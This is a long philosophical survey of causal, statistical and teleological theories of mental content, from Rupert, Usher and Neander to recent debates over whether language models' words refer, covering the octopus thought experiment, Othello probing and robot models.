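| Kind | Encounters | Encounters that caused the symbol | Success rate | Share of the symbol's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
| Kind 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Kind 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 of 8 |

On Rupert's theory, the symbol means kind 2, although kind 1 has caused it more often. Rupert uses the probability of "dog" given that a dog has caused some symbol, whereas Dretske used the probability of a dog given that "dog" has occurred.

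Comparing success rates rules out several causes that a symbol isn't about. A person's heart contributes to every symbol she tokens, so its success rate for any one of them is tiny. Tigers are mammals, but "tiger" doesn't mean mammal, because most mammals cause other symbols. An electrode that no surgeon has ever put in her brain has a success rate of 0. If two kinds have roughly equal success rates, far above the rest, the symbol is true of both. A jeweller who couldn't tell jadeite from nephrite could therefore still think about jade, which Fodor's conditions had failed to explain.

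Rupert needs the restriction to natural kinds to keep "dog" from meaning *dog, or fox that looks like a dog*. Foxes that look like dogs cause "dog" every time, so this mixed class would cause it at least as reliably as dogs alone. He excludes the class because no natural science has a use for it. He points out that the class of solid objects that have ever shattered a windscreen isn't a natural kind either, even though we can define it in purely physical terms.

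The woman tokened the same symbol for all 95 dogs and 5 foxes that visited her garden. Both success rates are 1, so her symbol is true of both dogs and foxes. If she had also met 45 foxes in daylight and recognised them, the rate for foxes would have been 5 in 50, and the symbol would have meant dog. This seems better than Dretske's result, because it reflects whether she can tell the animals apart. But a woman with the same eyes and brain who had never met a fox in daylight would mean something different by it, which is hard to believe.

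Questions are a problem too. A child who hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may think of a pig every time, yet sometimes fail to recognise a real pig in a field. The question then has a higher success rate than pigs, so "pig" would seem to mean the question. Rupert could reply that something is a question only because of what it means, so questions would not be a kind in any science that doesn't appeal to meaning. He could also say that his principle doesn't cover "pig", because it applies only to simple symbols that the thinker has no intentions about. His most plausible example of such a symbol is the one for *object* that guides an infant's reaching. He planned further principles for symbols like "tiger", whose meanings a thinker fixes using meanings she already has.

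### Noisy brains

The psychologist Marius Usher applied a similar idea to concepts in general, using Shannon's measure of information, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state it as two conditions. "Dog" means dog if and only if

P("dog" | dog) > P("dog" | *s*) for every other thing *s*, and

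P(dog | "dog") > P(dog | *r*) for every other symbol *r*.

The first condition is close to Rupert's. The second excludes symbols that are too general. Dogs might cause "mammal" more reliably than any other animal does, but "dog" is a better sign of a dog than "mammal" is, so "mammal" doesn't mean dog.

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that errors are part of the normal working of a noisy brain, not malfunctions, as teleosemanticists hold. He describes an experiment in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some neurons in the front of the brain came to respond to cats. When the task changed, some of these neurons began to respond to animals with long legs. Usher thinks they now represent long-legged animals, because that is what they now respond to, whereas a theory based on history probably implies that they still represent cats. A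 teleosemanticist could answer that the new training gave the neurons a new function. Usher anticipates this answer and objects that it uses present performance to choose which part of the history counts.

Usher accepts that, on this theory, Swampman can think about water if he can recognise it as well as we can, and that Oscar and his twin mean the same by "water", contrary to Putnam.

Dan Ryder's theory combines learning with function. A dog's fur, bark and tail go together because one kind of animal has all of them, and Ryder calls whatever explains such a pattern a *source of correlation*. *Models in the Brain* describes the cerebral cortex as a machine for building models of such regularities. His dissertation, *Neurosemantics*, proposes that a cell's function is to correspond to the source that tuned it. If dogs tuned a cell and a fox sets it off, the cell misrepresents the fox. Usher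 objects that the appeal to function adds nothing. The same cell would have been just as useful for making predictions if it had become tuned to cats, so its usefulness can't be what makes it represent dogs. Ryder can answer that evolution gave cells the general job of matching whatever tuned them, and that learning makes the job specific. The general job explains why the cell's response to the fox is an error, though Usher thinks statistics already explain that.

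### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián doubt that statistics can explain errors that happen most of the time. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so predators leave them alone. Suppose that 40% of such insects near a bird are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that an insect of either kind causes a certain state in the bird 60% of the time. The state then occurs with a bee in 24% of encounters and with a dronefly in 36%. It seems to mean bee, since the bird avoids the insects and has no reason to avoid harmless ones. If so, it is wrong more often than right. But because bees and droneflies are equally likely to cause the state, it fails Usher's first condition. On Rupert's theory it is true of both, and it would mean dronefly if bees evolved to look a little less like typical bees. Rupert discusses a similar case, in which females mate with males of the wrong species,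 and doubts that we know what their symbol should mean. Millikan's theory can more easily explain why the bird's state means bee, because avoiding these insects has helped birds only when the insects were bees.

Choosing the best match also prevents two symbols from meaning the same thing. When someone watches and hears a ball roll behind a screen, cells in the visual and auditory parts of her brain may both represent its path. If one group is even slightly better evidence of the path, the other fails Usher's second condition. Relaxing the condition to allow ties would not help much, since two groups of cells will rarely be equally good evidence.

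### From the worm to the retina

Statistical theories also have trouble ruling out the intermediate links in the causal chain. Some brain cells respond to faces, but only through earlier cells in the visual system, and their activity depends more closely on those earlier cells than on faces. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that, on these theories, the face cells represent other parts of the brain. Rupert could reply that patterns of light and neural activity are not natural kinds, but then he could not explain how people have thoughts about light and neurons. If such patterns and activity are natural kinds, the problem remains.

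Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to functions, as Neander did. A toad's visual system has the function of producing T5.2 activity in response to worms, and also in response to worm-shaped images on the retina, since that is how it responds to worms. In 2013 Neander proposed a way to choose between the two. The image carries information about the worm but not the reverse, because a worm may be there with no toad looking. The activity therefore represents the worm.

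Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes Peter Schulte's counterexample to Neander. Imagine an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that have evolved to catch only the red ones because they need potassium. The insect's redness carries information about the potassium inside it, so on Neander's rule the toad's sensory state would mean something like *potassium-rich food*. This conflicts with her view that sensory states represent only visible features.

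Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, therefore turned to perceptual constancy. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar reports that an object 1 cm high produces an image spanning 2 degrees of a toad's retina when far away and 32 degrees when close, but the toad's cells respond in the same way to both. An object of the right shape is present whenever the cells normally respond, but no single image is. To rule out the content *this image or that one or a third*, Schulte adds that a state represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. He also holds that it represents the most immediate of the natural causes, so the toad's state means red and not potassium.

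Garson objects that the naturalness requirement is ad hoc. This seems right, since simply excluding disjunctions would have solved Fodor's problem from the start. Garson prefers Dretske's 1986 answer, which relied on an animal's ability to learn new signs of the same thing. Critics had replied that at any given time the animal has learned only a limited number of signs. Garson answers that its brain has the function of responding to whatever signs it learns, not to any particular list. Dretske's answer covers only animals that can learn new signs, while Schulte's was meant to cover perception in general. Schulte defended his solution against Garson in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

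Balthazar raises a different objection. Suppose a species' visual systems can cope with changes in the light but have never had to, because the light has never changed. Each colour has then always produced the same pattern on its members' eyes. Both the pattern and the colour have been present on every occasion that shaped the system, so Schulte's argument gives no reason to prefer the colour. Balthazar calls this objection minor, because Schulte could require that ancestors actually used the ability. Balthazar's main argument is that even when they did, some single kind of stimulation close to the eye was present throughout, so the content is still not definite.

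### Content without a cause

Some critics of causal theories argue that a state can have content without the right causes. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor offered only sufficient conditions for content, so they can accept such cases, but each case they accept reduces how much their theories explain.

Numbers are an obvious problem for causal theories. The addition function is abstract and can't cause anything, so it can't cause a symbol to mean *plus*. Causal theorists usually say that such symbols get their content from their roles, which is how inner-role theorists explain "and". It is sensible to explain different symbols in different ways, but logical words occur in a great many thoughts. The thought that there is no dog in the garden contains a symbol for negation, so a causal theory can explain only part of its content.

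Unicorns can't cause thoughts either, because they don't exist. Fodor suggests that there could still be a law about unicorns. This doesn't help with Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed to orbit inside Mercury, because no law is about an individual. A causal theorist can say that "unicorn" is a complex symbol made up of "horse" and "horn", and "Vulcan" of symbols for a planet and its place near the sun. The causal theory then has to explain only the parts. Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, as he had Neptune, to explain another planet's orbit, so he probably had such a description in mind, but it is less clear that everyone who thinks about unicorns does.

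Todd Buras pointed out in 2009 that some thoughts are about themselves, such as "This thought was caused by LSD", and that nothing causes itself. According to the encyclopedia, a causal theorist can answer this by explaining the parts of the thought and how they combine, without supposing that the whole thought is about its cause.

### Content from experience

In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson raised a more ambitious objection. They begin with what it is like to see a red apple, or to hope to discover a new Mersenne prime (a prime number that is one less than a power of 2). If two people's experiences are exactly alike, and it seems to one that there is a red apple in front of her, it seems so to the other too, whether or not either is right. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the two share a kind of content that experience alone supplies, which philosophers call *phenomenal intentionality*.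 They add that experience depends only on what is inside a person. Light from an apple may trigger an experience of red, but it is not part of the experience. If both claims are true, some content depends on nothing outside the thinker.

Dretske and Michael Tye reject the second claim. On their view, called *representationalism*, what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on how the person is connected with her surroundings. Two people with identical brains could therefore have different experiences. This answer preserves the causal theory, but on a version like Dretske's, it implies that Swampman would have no experiences until he had learned something. Neander and Papineau also thought that Swampman represented nothing, but they were reluctant to deny that he had experiences.

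A causal theorist could also accept Horgan and Tienson's conclusion but question how much of mental content it explains. If Putnam is right about Oscar and his twin, they have the same experiences but think about different liquids, so a causal theory is still needed to explain that difference.

### The right causes and the wrong content

A causal theory has a worse problem if something can meet its conditions without having the content it predicts. Artiga and Sebastián note that information is everywhere, so a theory of what a symbol means must also explain why it means anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that gives sufficient conditions for a symbol to mean *dog* also explains why the symbol means anything. That is true if nothing except mental symbols can meet the conditions, as Fodor tried to ensure. But Rupert's conditions apply only to items that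 already belong to a language of thought, so he has to explain separately how something comes to belong to one. According to Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, cognitive scientists postulate inner items that stand for other things in order to explain how a person, animal or artificial system performs a task. A correlation that the system never uses would not help explain how it performs the task.

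Angela Mendelovici argued in 2013 that a symbol could be wrong in the same way every time. Imagine a symbol that means *heavy in itself*, a property nothing has, because weight depends on gravity. On earth, the same sorts of object always cause it. Someone with this symbol may conclude that a boulder would be as hard to lift on the moon as on earth, and Mendelovici thinks we can explain this mistake only if the symbol can represent a property that doesn't exist. On a causal theory, the symbol must mean something that does cause it, such as being heavy on earth. Similarly, some philosophers believe that nothing is really coloured, which would make every token of "red" false. A theory of content shouldn't settle whether these philosophers are right.

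Artiga defended teleosemantics against her the same year, arguing that it allows for most cases of this kind and that the others are not a serious objection. On Millikan's theory, a signal can be wrong every time today if it was right often enough in the past to be useful. A symbol that has never been right is harder to allow for, but the boulder may not be such a case. Perhaps the person's symbol means *heavy here*, and her mistake is to believe that things weigh the same everywhere. Mendelovici defended her argument again in 2016.

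In 1997, Robert Cummins questioned how a thinker could acquire her first symbols if a causal theory were true. On such a theory, to have the symbol "dog" she must be able to detect dogs. She detects them partly by knowing that they have tails and fur, and to know this she needs symbols for tails and fur. To have those, she must be able to detect tails and fur, which takes further knowledge. So it seems she would need a language of thought before she could acquire one.

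Rupert replied at length in 2001, but his 1999 theory already suggests an answer. He agrees that a symbol can't always depend on symbols that already have content, because this would lead to a regress. On his theory, an infant's first symbols depend on brain mechanisms that need not represent anything. A mechanism that responds to edges can help connect objects with her symbol for objects, though she has no beliefs about edges. She can then use her first symbols to learn others. This answers Cummins if there are enough first symbols to build on, and psychologists would have to find out whether there are.

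Jason Bridges argued in 2006 that causal theorists make two claims that can't both be true. The first is that for a symbol to mean dog just is for dogs to reliably cause it. The second is that it is a law that dogs cause symbols that mean dog, and that this law holds because of mechanisms such as the eyes. If the first claim is true, no mechanism could explain why dogs cause symbols that mean dog, just as no mechanism explains why gold has atomic number 79, since gold just is the element with that number.

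In 2008 Rupert rejected the claim about what meaning consists in, partly because natural scientists don't appeal to what things consist in. Bridges's own example of gold makes this reason hard to accept, since chemists do say what gold is. A better reply is that the law connects dogs with a symbol identified by its form, such as a pattern of firing in the brain. The eyes explain why dogs cause the pattern, and being caused by dogs makes the pattern mean dog.

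### Cows and undetached cow parts

Quine's rabbit parts, which led Fodor to bring inference into his theory, are still a difficulty for the newer theories. When Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, asked other philosophers whether the attempt to explain content in natural terms had failed, Frances Egan answered that none of the proposed relations is precise enough to separate cows from undetached cow parts. Ken Aizawa agreed that small changes to the theories would not solve this, and could think of no major advance since 1993. He also recalled that David Chalmers once asked the philosophers at a summer institute which approach to original content was the most promising, and the most popular answer was Searle's. Aizawa suspected this was partly because many of them had studied at Berkeley, where Searle taught.

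Ryder concedes in *On thinking of kinds* that naturalistic theories have a poor record of explaining how we represent kinds. But he replied to Egan that undetached parts of objects are not a serious rival to objects as what we represent. Biologists mention objects, not their undetached parts, when they explain why a visual system that tracks objects evolved, just as physicists say that protons, not undetached parts of protons, attract electrons. In his view, anyone who denies that explanations in terms of whole objects are better has a problem with all of science, not just with theories of content.

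This is a good answer about cow parts, but it doesn't settle every case. Aizawa's example was colour vision in primates, which may have evolved because it helped them find fruit. Their visual systems might represent fruit, or they might represent red, roundish things, which are usually fruit. A biologist could give either explanation, so Ryder can't dismiss either one as unnatural.

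## Since 2020: whether language models' words refer to things

When Searle imagined a sealed room that answered questions in Chinese, nobody could build a machine that did this. Chatbots based on large language models now do, and the first of these models learned from text alone. Philosophers can therefore ask whether the word "dog" refers to dogs when a real machine uses it.

Engineers train a language model on a vast collection of text that people have written. Software cuts the text into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words. The model represents each piece as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and multiplies and adds these numbers to calculate a probability for every piece that might come next. After "The dog chased the", for example, it might make "cat" fairly probable and "sofa" very improbable. The software checks which piece came next and adjusts the model to make that piece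 slightly more probable in that context. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Nobody writes a script about restaurants for the model, as Schank did for his program, and the model has no contact with dogs.

Researchers disagreed about whether a model trained only on text could understand language. In a 2022 survey reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-processing researchers agreed that it could in a non-trivial sense.

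### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of text could teach a model what words mean. They defined *form* as marks, sounds or bytes, and *meaning* as the relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened. Text gives a model only forms, so they concluded that the model could not learn this relation from it.

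In their example, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict the second speaker's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers the first speaker in the second's place. It handles small talk well. When she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it sends back praise that her friend often used in reply to similar messages, and she is satisfied. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across sticks or bears, so it can't help.

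Searle had assumed that the man's answers would be perfect. Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would eventually give answers that showed it didn't understand. When they asked GPT-2 the question about the bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that later models often give plausible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller can still say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one.

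Bender and Koller also argued that a model that had seen only the text of Java programs could not learn to run one. Colleagues pointed out that collections of Java code include tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests would have some grounding. Ordinary text also describes the results of actions, as in recipes and repair manuals, so a model trained on text may have more than form to learn from.

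Fodor's theory gives a different reason for doubting that the octopus thinks about coconuts. Coconuts cause the speakers to type "coconut", and the typed word causes some state in the octopus. The word would still cause that state if coconuts no longer made anyone type it, but coconuts couldn't cause the state if the word didn't. By Fodor's test, the state therefore means the word and not the fruit, just as "smoke" means smoke and not the fire that produced it. The same argument applies to a model that has learned only from text.

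### Postage stamps and colour words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) replied that Bender and Koller had assumed without showing that meaning requires reference. People understand "justice" although there is nothing to point to, and "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps a person has seen. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and they would be stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters so that the letters are delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning is mostly its conceptual role, so a model that connects "stamp" with "pay", "letter" and "deliver" in the right ways already has much of the word's meaning.

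They think language models can learn these roles from text because the roles in people's minds produced the text. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

The stamp example shows that a word doesn't mean only the things its user has met, but Fodor would agree, because his laws cover stamps that nobody has ever seen. Piantadosi and Hill's account also faces the old difficulty about Twin Earth. Suppose people on Twin Earth have written exactly the same text as we have. A model trained on it in the same way would be identical to ours, yet the people who wrote "water" there were writing about XYZ. Piantadosi and Hill allow that reference is an optional part of a word's role and matters for some words. But to explain what "water" refers to, they would need a causal theory, as Block did.

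Studies of colour words give them some support. In a 2021 study they cite, Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure of the colours themselves. Patel and Pavlick then gave models a few examples that paired a colour word with its coordinates, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100], and the models could match the rest of their colour words to colours. The models' knowledge was like Carnap's railway map, on which a few station names would be enough for a reader to identify the railway. The findings suggest that models can learn from text how colours are related. But the coordinates are also text, and they stand for colours only because people use them that way.

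### What Luke says about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue from the history of words. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read, but he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, as in Kripke's chain. A model trained on the same sentence might get the name in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever it has or hasn't experienced, but they don't claim to have shown that it does belong.

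They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where he can read messages on a screen and send replies. If he learned to write sensible messages, such as a plea to be let out, most people would say that his words were about the world outside. Izzy is even more isolated than Searle's man, but he is a human being who wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that a system without wants could refer to things.

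Kripke's chain also relies on speakers' intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Mandelkern and Linzen's view doesn't follow from theories like Kripke's. A person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so these theories may show that reference requires little knowledge, but not that it requires no intention. According to the paper, words have meaning only because of the speaker's intentions and similar states, and models have none. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require a minimal, implicit intention to follow the community's usage, such as a small child has, but they leave open whether models have one.

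One argument for requiring intentions is that many expressions have several possible meanings, and only the speaker's intention selects one. But Rhee observes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) that models can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Something in the model must make this distinction, though it needn't be an intention. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can connect a model's words with things, as Koch argued in 2025 for names and some other terms, but thinks we also need to know what in the model uses the connection. Rhee's answer is a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, inferences and corrections that go with an expression. These leave traces in language, which training turns into relations among numbers. Like Block's theory, Rhee's account combines a role inside the system with a connection to the outside world.

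Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything. A recording of Luke reading his message aloud would also contain a word that refers to Peano, but nobody thinks the tape is thinking about Peano. Their argument could therefore be sound even if a model's words have only derived intentionality.

### Two conditions for a vector

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a stronger claim, that some states inside models have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. They first circulated the paper in 2023, and a journal published the final version in February 2026. They ask Harnad's question about grounding, but about vectors instead of symbols. Researchers also use "grounding" for links between words and pictures, between one word and another, or between words and a store of facts.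 Coelho Mollo and Millière set these aside because each connects one representation with another and doesn't explain how any representation connects with the world.

They take their two conditions from the theories of Millikan, Neander and Shea. A state must carry information about something because of causal connections with it, and selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. They think models easily meet the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it. Models depend entirely on what people have written, but those people had dealt with the world.

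The second condition is harder to meet, because the training described above rewards only the correct prediction of text. But companies usually train their chatbots further. In *preference tuning*, people compare two answers to the same question, and software changes the model to make the answer they preferred more probable. Suppose people always choose the answer with fewer falsehoods. States that help the model produce true answers will then persist because of their relation to the facts, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view these states acquire the function of tracking the facts. If one of these states occurs when the facts are different, it misrepresents the facts.

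Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference tuning is too marginal to give a model intentionality it would otherwise lack, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a model performs is a separate question from whether its states are meaningful, because very simple organisms can have meaningful states and impressive outputs can be meaningless.

A more serious problem is that the people who judge the answers, like the teacher in Dretske's learning period, reward what they *believe* to be true. If they share a mistake about foxes, training will strengthen the states that lead the model to repeat it. The function of these states might therefore be to track what the judges will accept, not what is true. Wojciech Kryszak made a related point in a comment on a post about the paper. He noted that engineers also adjust a simple industrial controller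 until it works, and that in both cases a person decides what counts as success. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges usually check the facts, so the truth of an answer explains why they approve of it. But both properties may have helped these states persist, just as being food and being small, dark and moving both helped the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to choose between such contents. They think worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided if theories of content are scientific explanations. This leaves a large gap, since most of the theories in this debate were meant to explain why a symbol means dog and not dog-or-fox.

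Because their account depends on history, it has the same consequence for models as other historical accounts have for Swampman. If an untrained model happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would give the same answers, but its states would at first have no meaning.

### A board inside the model

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text, without preference tuning, can sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer to things. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main example is a model that learned to play the board game Othello.

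In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps, so a square can change hands many times. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. To test whether it kept track of the board, they used *probes*, small separate programs that learn to read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probes could do this, but simple ones did worse than more complicated ones.

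In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a simple probe worked if it classified each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as empty, black or white. About 100,000 of their 3.5 million training games were enough to train the probes, which they tested on 1,000 other games. For comparison, they also trained a probe on a network with random weights, and guessed the most likely colour of each square at each stage of a game. Another group's probe, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), turned 512 numbers from the model into three scores for each of the 64 squares, and worked even on a model with a single layer.

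A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's inner numbers. When they switched a square from the opponent's to the player's in those numbers, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a creature that calls out legal moves and has laid out seeds in the same pattern as the discs. If someone moves a seed and the next call changes to match, the creature must be using the seeds to choose its calls.

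Millikan's theory fits this result well. The later stages of the model use the internal state for a square to predict a move, and this has helped them only when the state matched the board. On her theory, the state therefore means something like *this square is mine*, and it is false when the researchers alter it, just as the bacterium's magnets misrepresent when a bar magnet moves them. Dretske could agree that the model learned to use the state because of what it indicated, if the state was reliable enough during training.

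The result is harder for Fodor to explain, because the position after the latest move didn't cause the model's state. The list of moves caused the state, and the same moves produced the position, so his theory seems to imply that the state means something about the list.

An inner-role theorist can say that the states have content because they are related to one another as the squares are. But the starting position and the rules stay the same if we turn the board halfway round, so these relations don't distinguish one corner from the opposite corner. People's labels for the squares would have to settle which corner a state is about. Searle could do all the model's arithmetic, and keep its inner board up to date, without knowing that it had anything to do with a game.

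It is unclear how far the result applies to models trained on ordinary text. Othello has fixed rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect states of this kind only in limited areas. In their 2026 post on the paper, they also suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts. The Othello model is a mild example, since people usually see black and white discs on the board, while the model's states classify the squares relative to the player whose turn it is. Similarly, a state that we interpret as *dog* might have a content that usually, but not always, coincides with dogs.

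### Cameras and arms

CLIP, an early model trained on images as well as text, learned to match pictures with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything in the world, because the training rewarded only correct matches. They conclude that training on images isn't sufficient for grounding. It isn't necessary either, if a model trained only on text can meet both conditions. Their doubt about CLIP seems inconsistent with what they say about Othello. If tracking the board is a good way to predict moves, tracking whether a picture contains a dog is a good way to choose its caption.

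Fodor would think images matter for a different reason. A model that receives words and pictures has more than one route from dogs to its inner state, so the state's link with dogs no longer depends only on its link with the word. As with a person who can see a dog from several sides, this keeps the theory from assigning the state the wrong content but doesn't establish the right content.

Engineers have also connected language models to robots. In an early system called SayCan, a language model divided a spoken request into simple steps, and separate software carried them out. The robot's successes and failures had no effect on the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting it to the robot gave its words no new content. SayCan closely resembles the robot Searle described, whose engineers attached a body to a computer that already had its program.

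Newer robots use *vision-language-action models*. Engineers usually take a model trained on text, or on text and images, and train it further to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière's post discusses Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, in which some inner states persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended result. *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) cites a model from Xiaomi that learned from over 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movements.

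Such machines have the connections with the world that the robot reply requires. If the kitchen robot used a model of this kind, Fodor's test for its symbol "hamburger" would be the same as before, but Dretske and Millikan would look at what the training rewarded. If the robot only learned to copy recorded movements, its states persisted because they helped it match the recordings. Their connection with hamburgers would then depend on the people who made the recordings, much as a chatbot's connection with the facts depends on the people who judge its answers. If the robot also learned from its own successes and failures, its states could acquire the function of tracking hamburgers more directly. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that training on images and text doesn't explicitly ground models in action and reward.

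Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for signs that a robot model tracks changes in its surroundings. They trained probes to predict, from the model's internal activity, the difference between the numbers representing two successive states of the environment. The probes did better than the baselines, and there were hints from tests of an earlier version that the model had become better at tracking these changes with training. The results show that the model's activity contains information about the changes, but not that the robot acts on it.

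*10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says robots still have difficulty interpreting the current situation, anticipating the desired outcome and connecting both with the physical world. A robot's state can be wrong about something only if it is about that thing, so the robot's mistakes don't show that its states have no content.

Searle could give the same answer about these robots that he gave in 1980. Wolfgang Stegemann argued similarly, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, that a machine's states can correlate with the world without the machine understanding anything, however complicated the causes are. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say that content requires a function as well as a correlation, and they don't claim that a machine whose states have content understands anything.

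It can also be hard to say what would have the content. Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with stored memories, search tools and programs that act on a computer or in the physical world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content would belong to the original model, to one component or to the whole running system. Rey said that in Searle's robot the whole system would understand, but a system that can add new tools and memories as it works may have no clear boundary.
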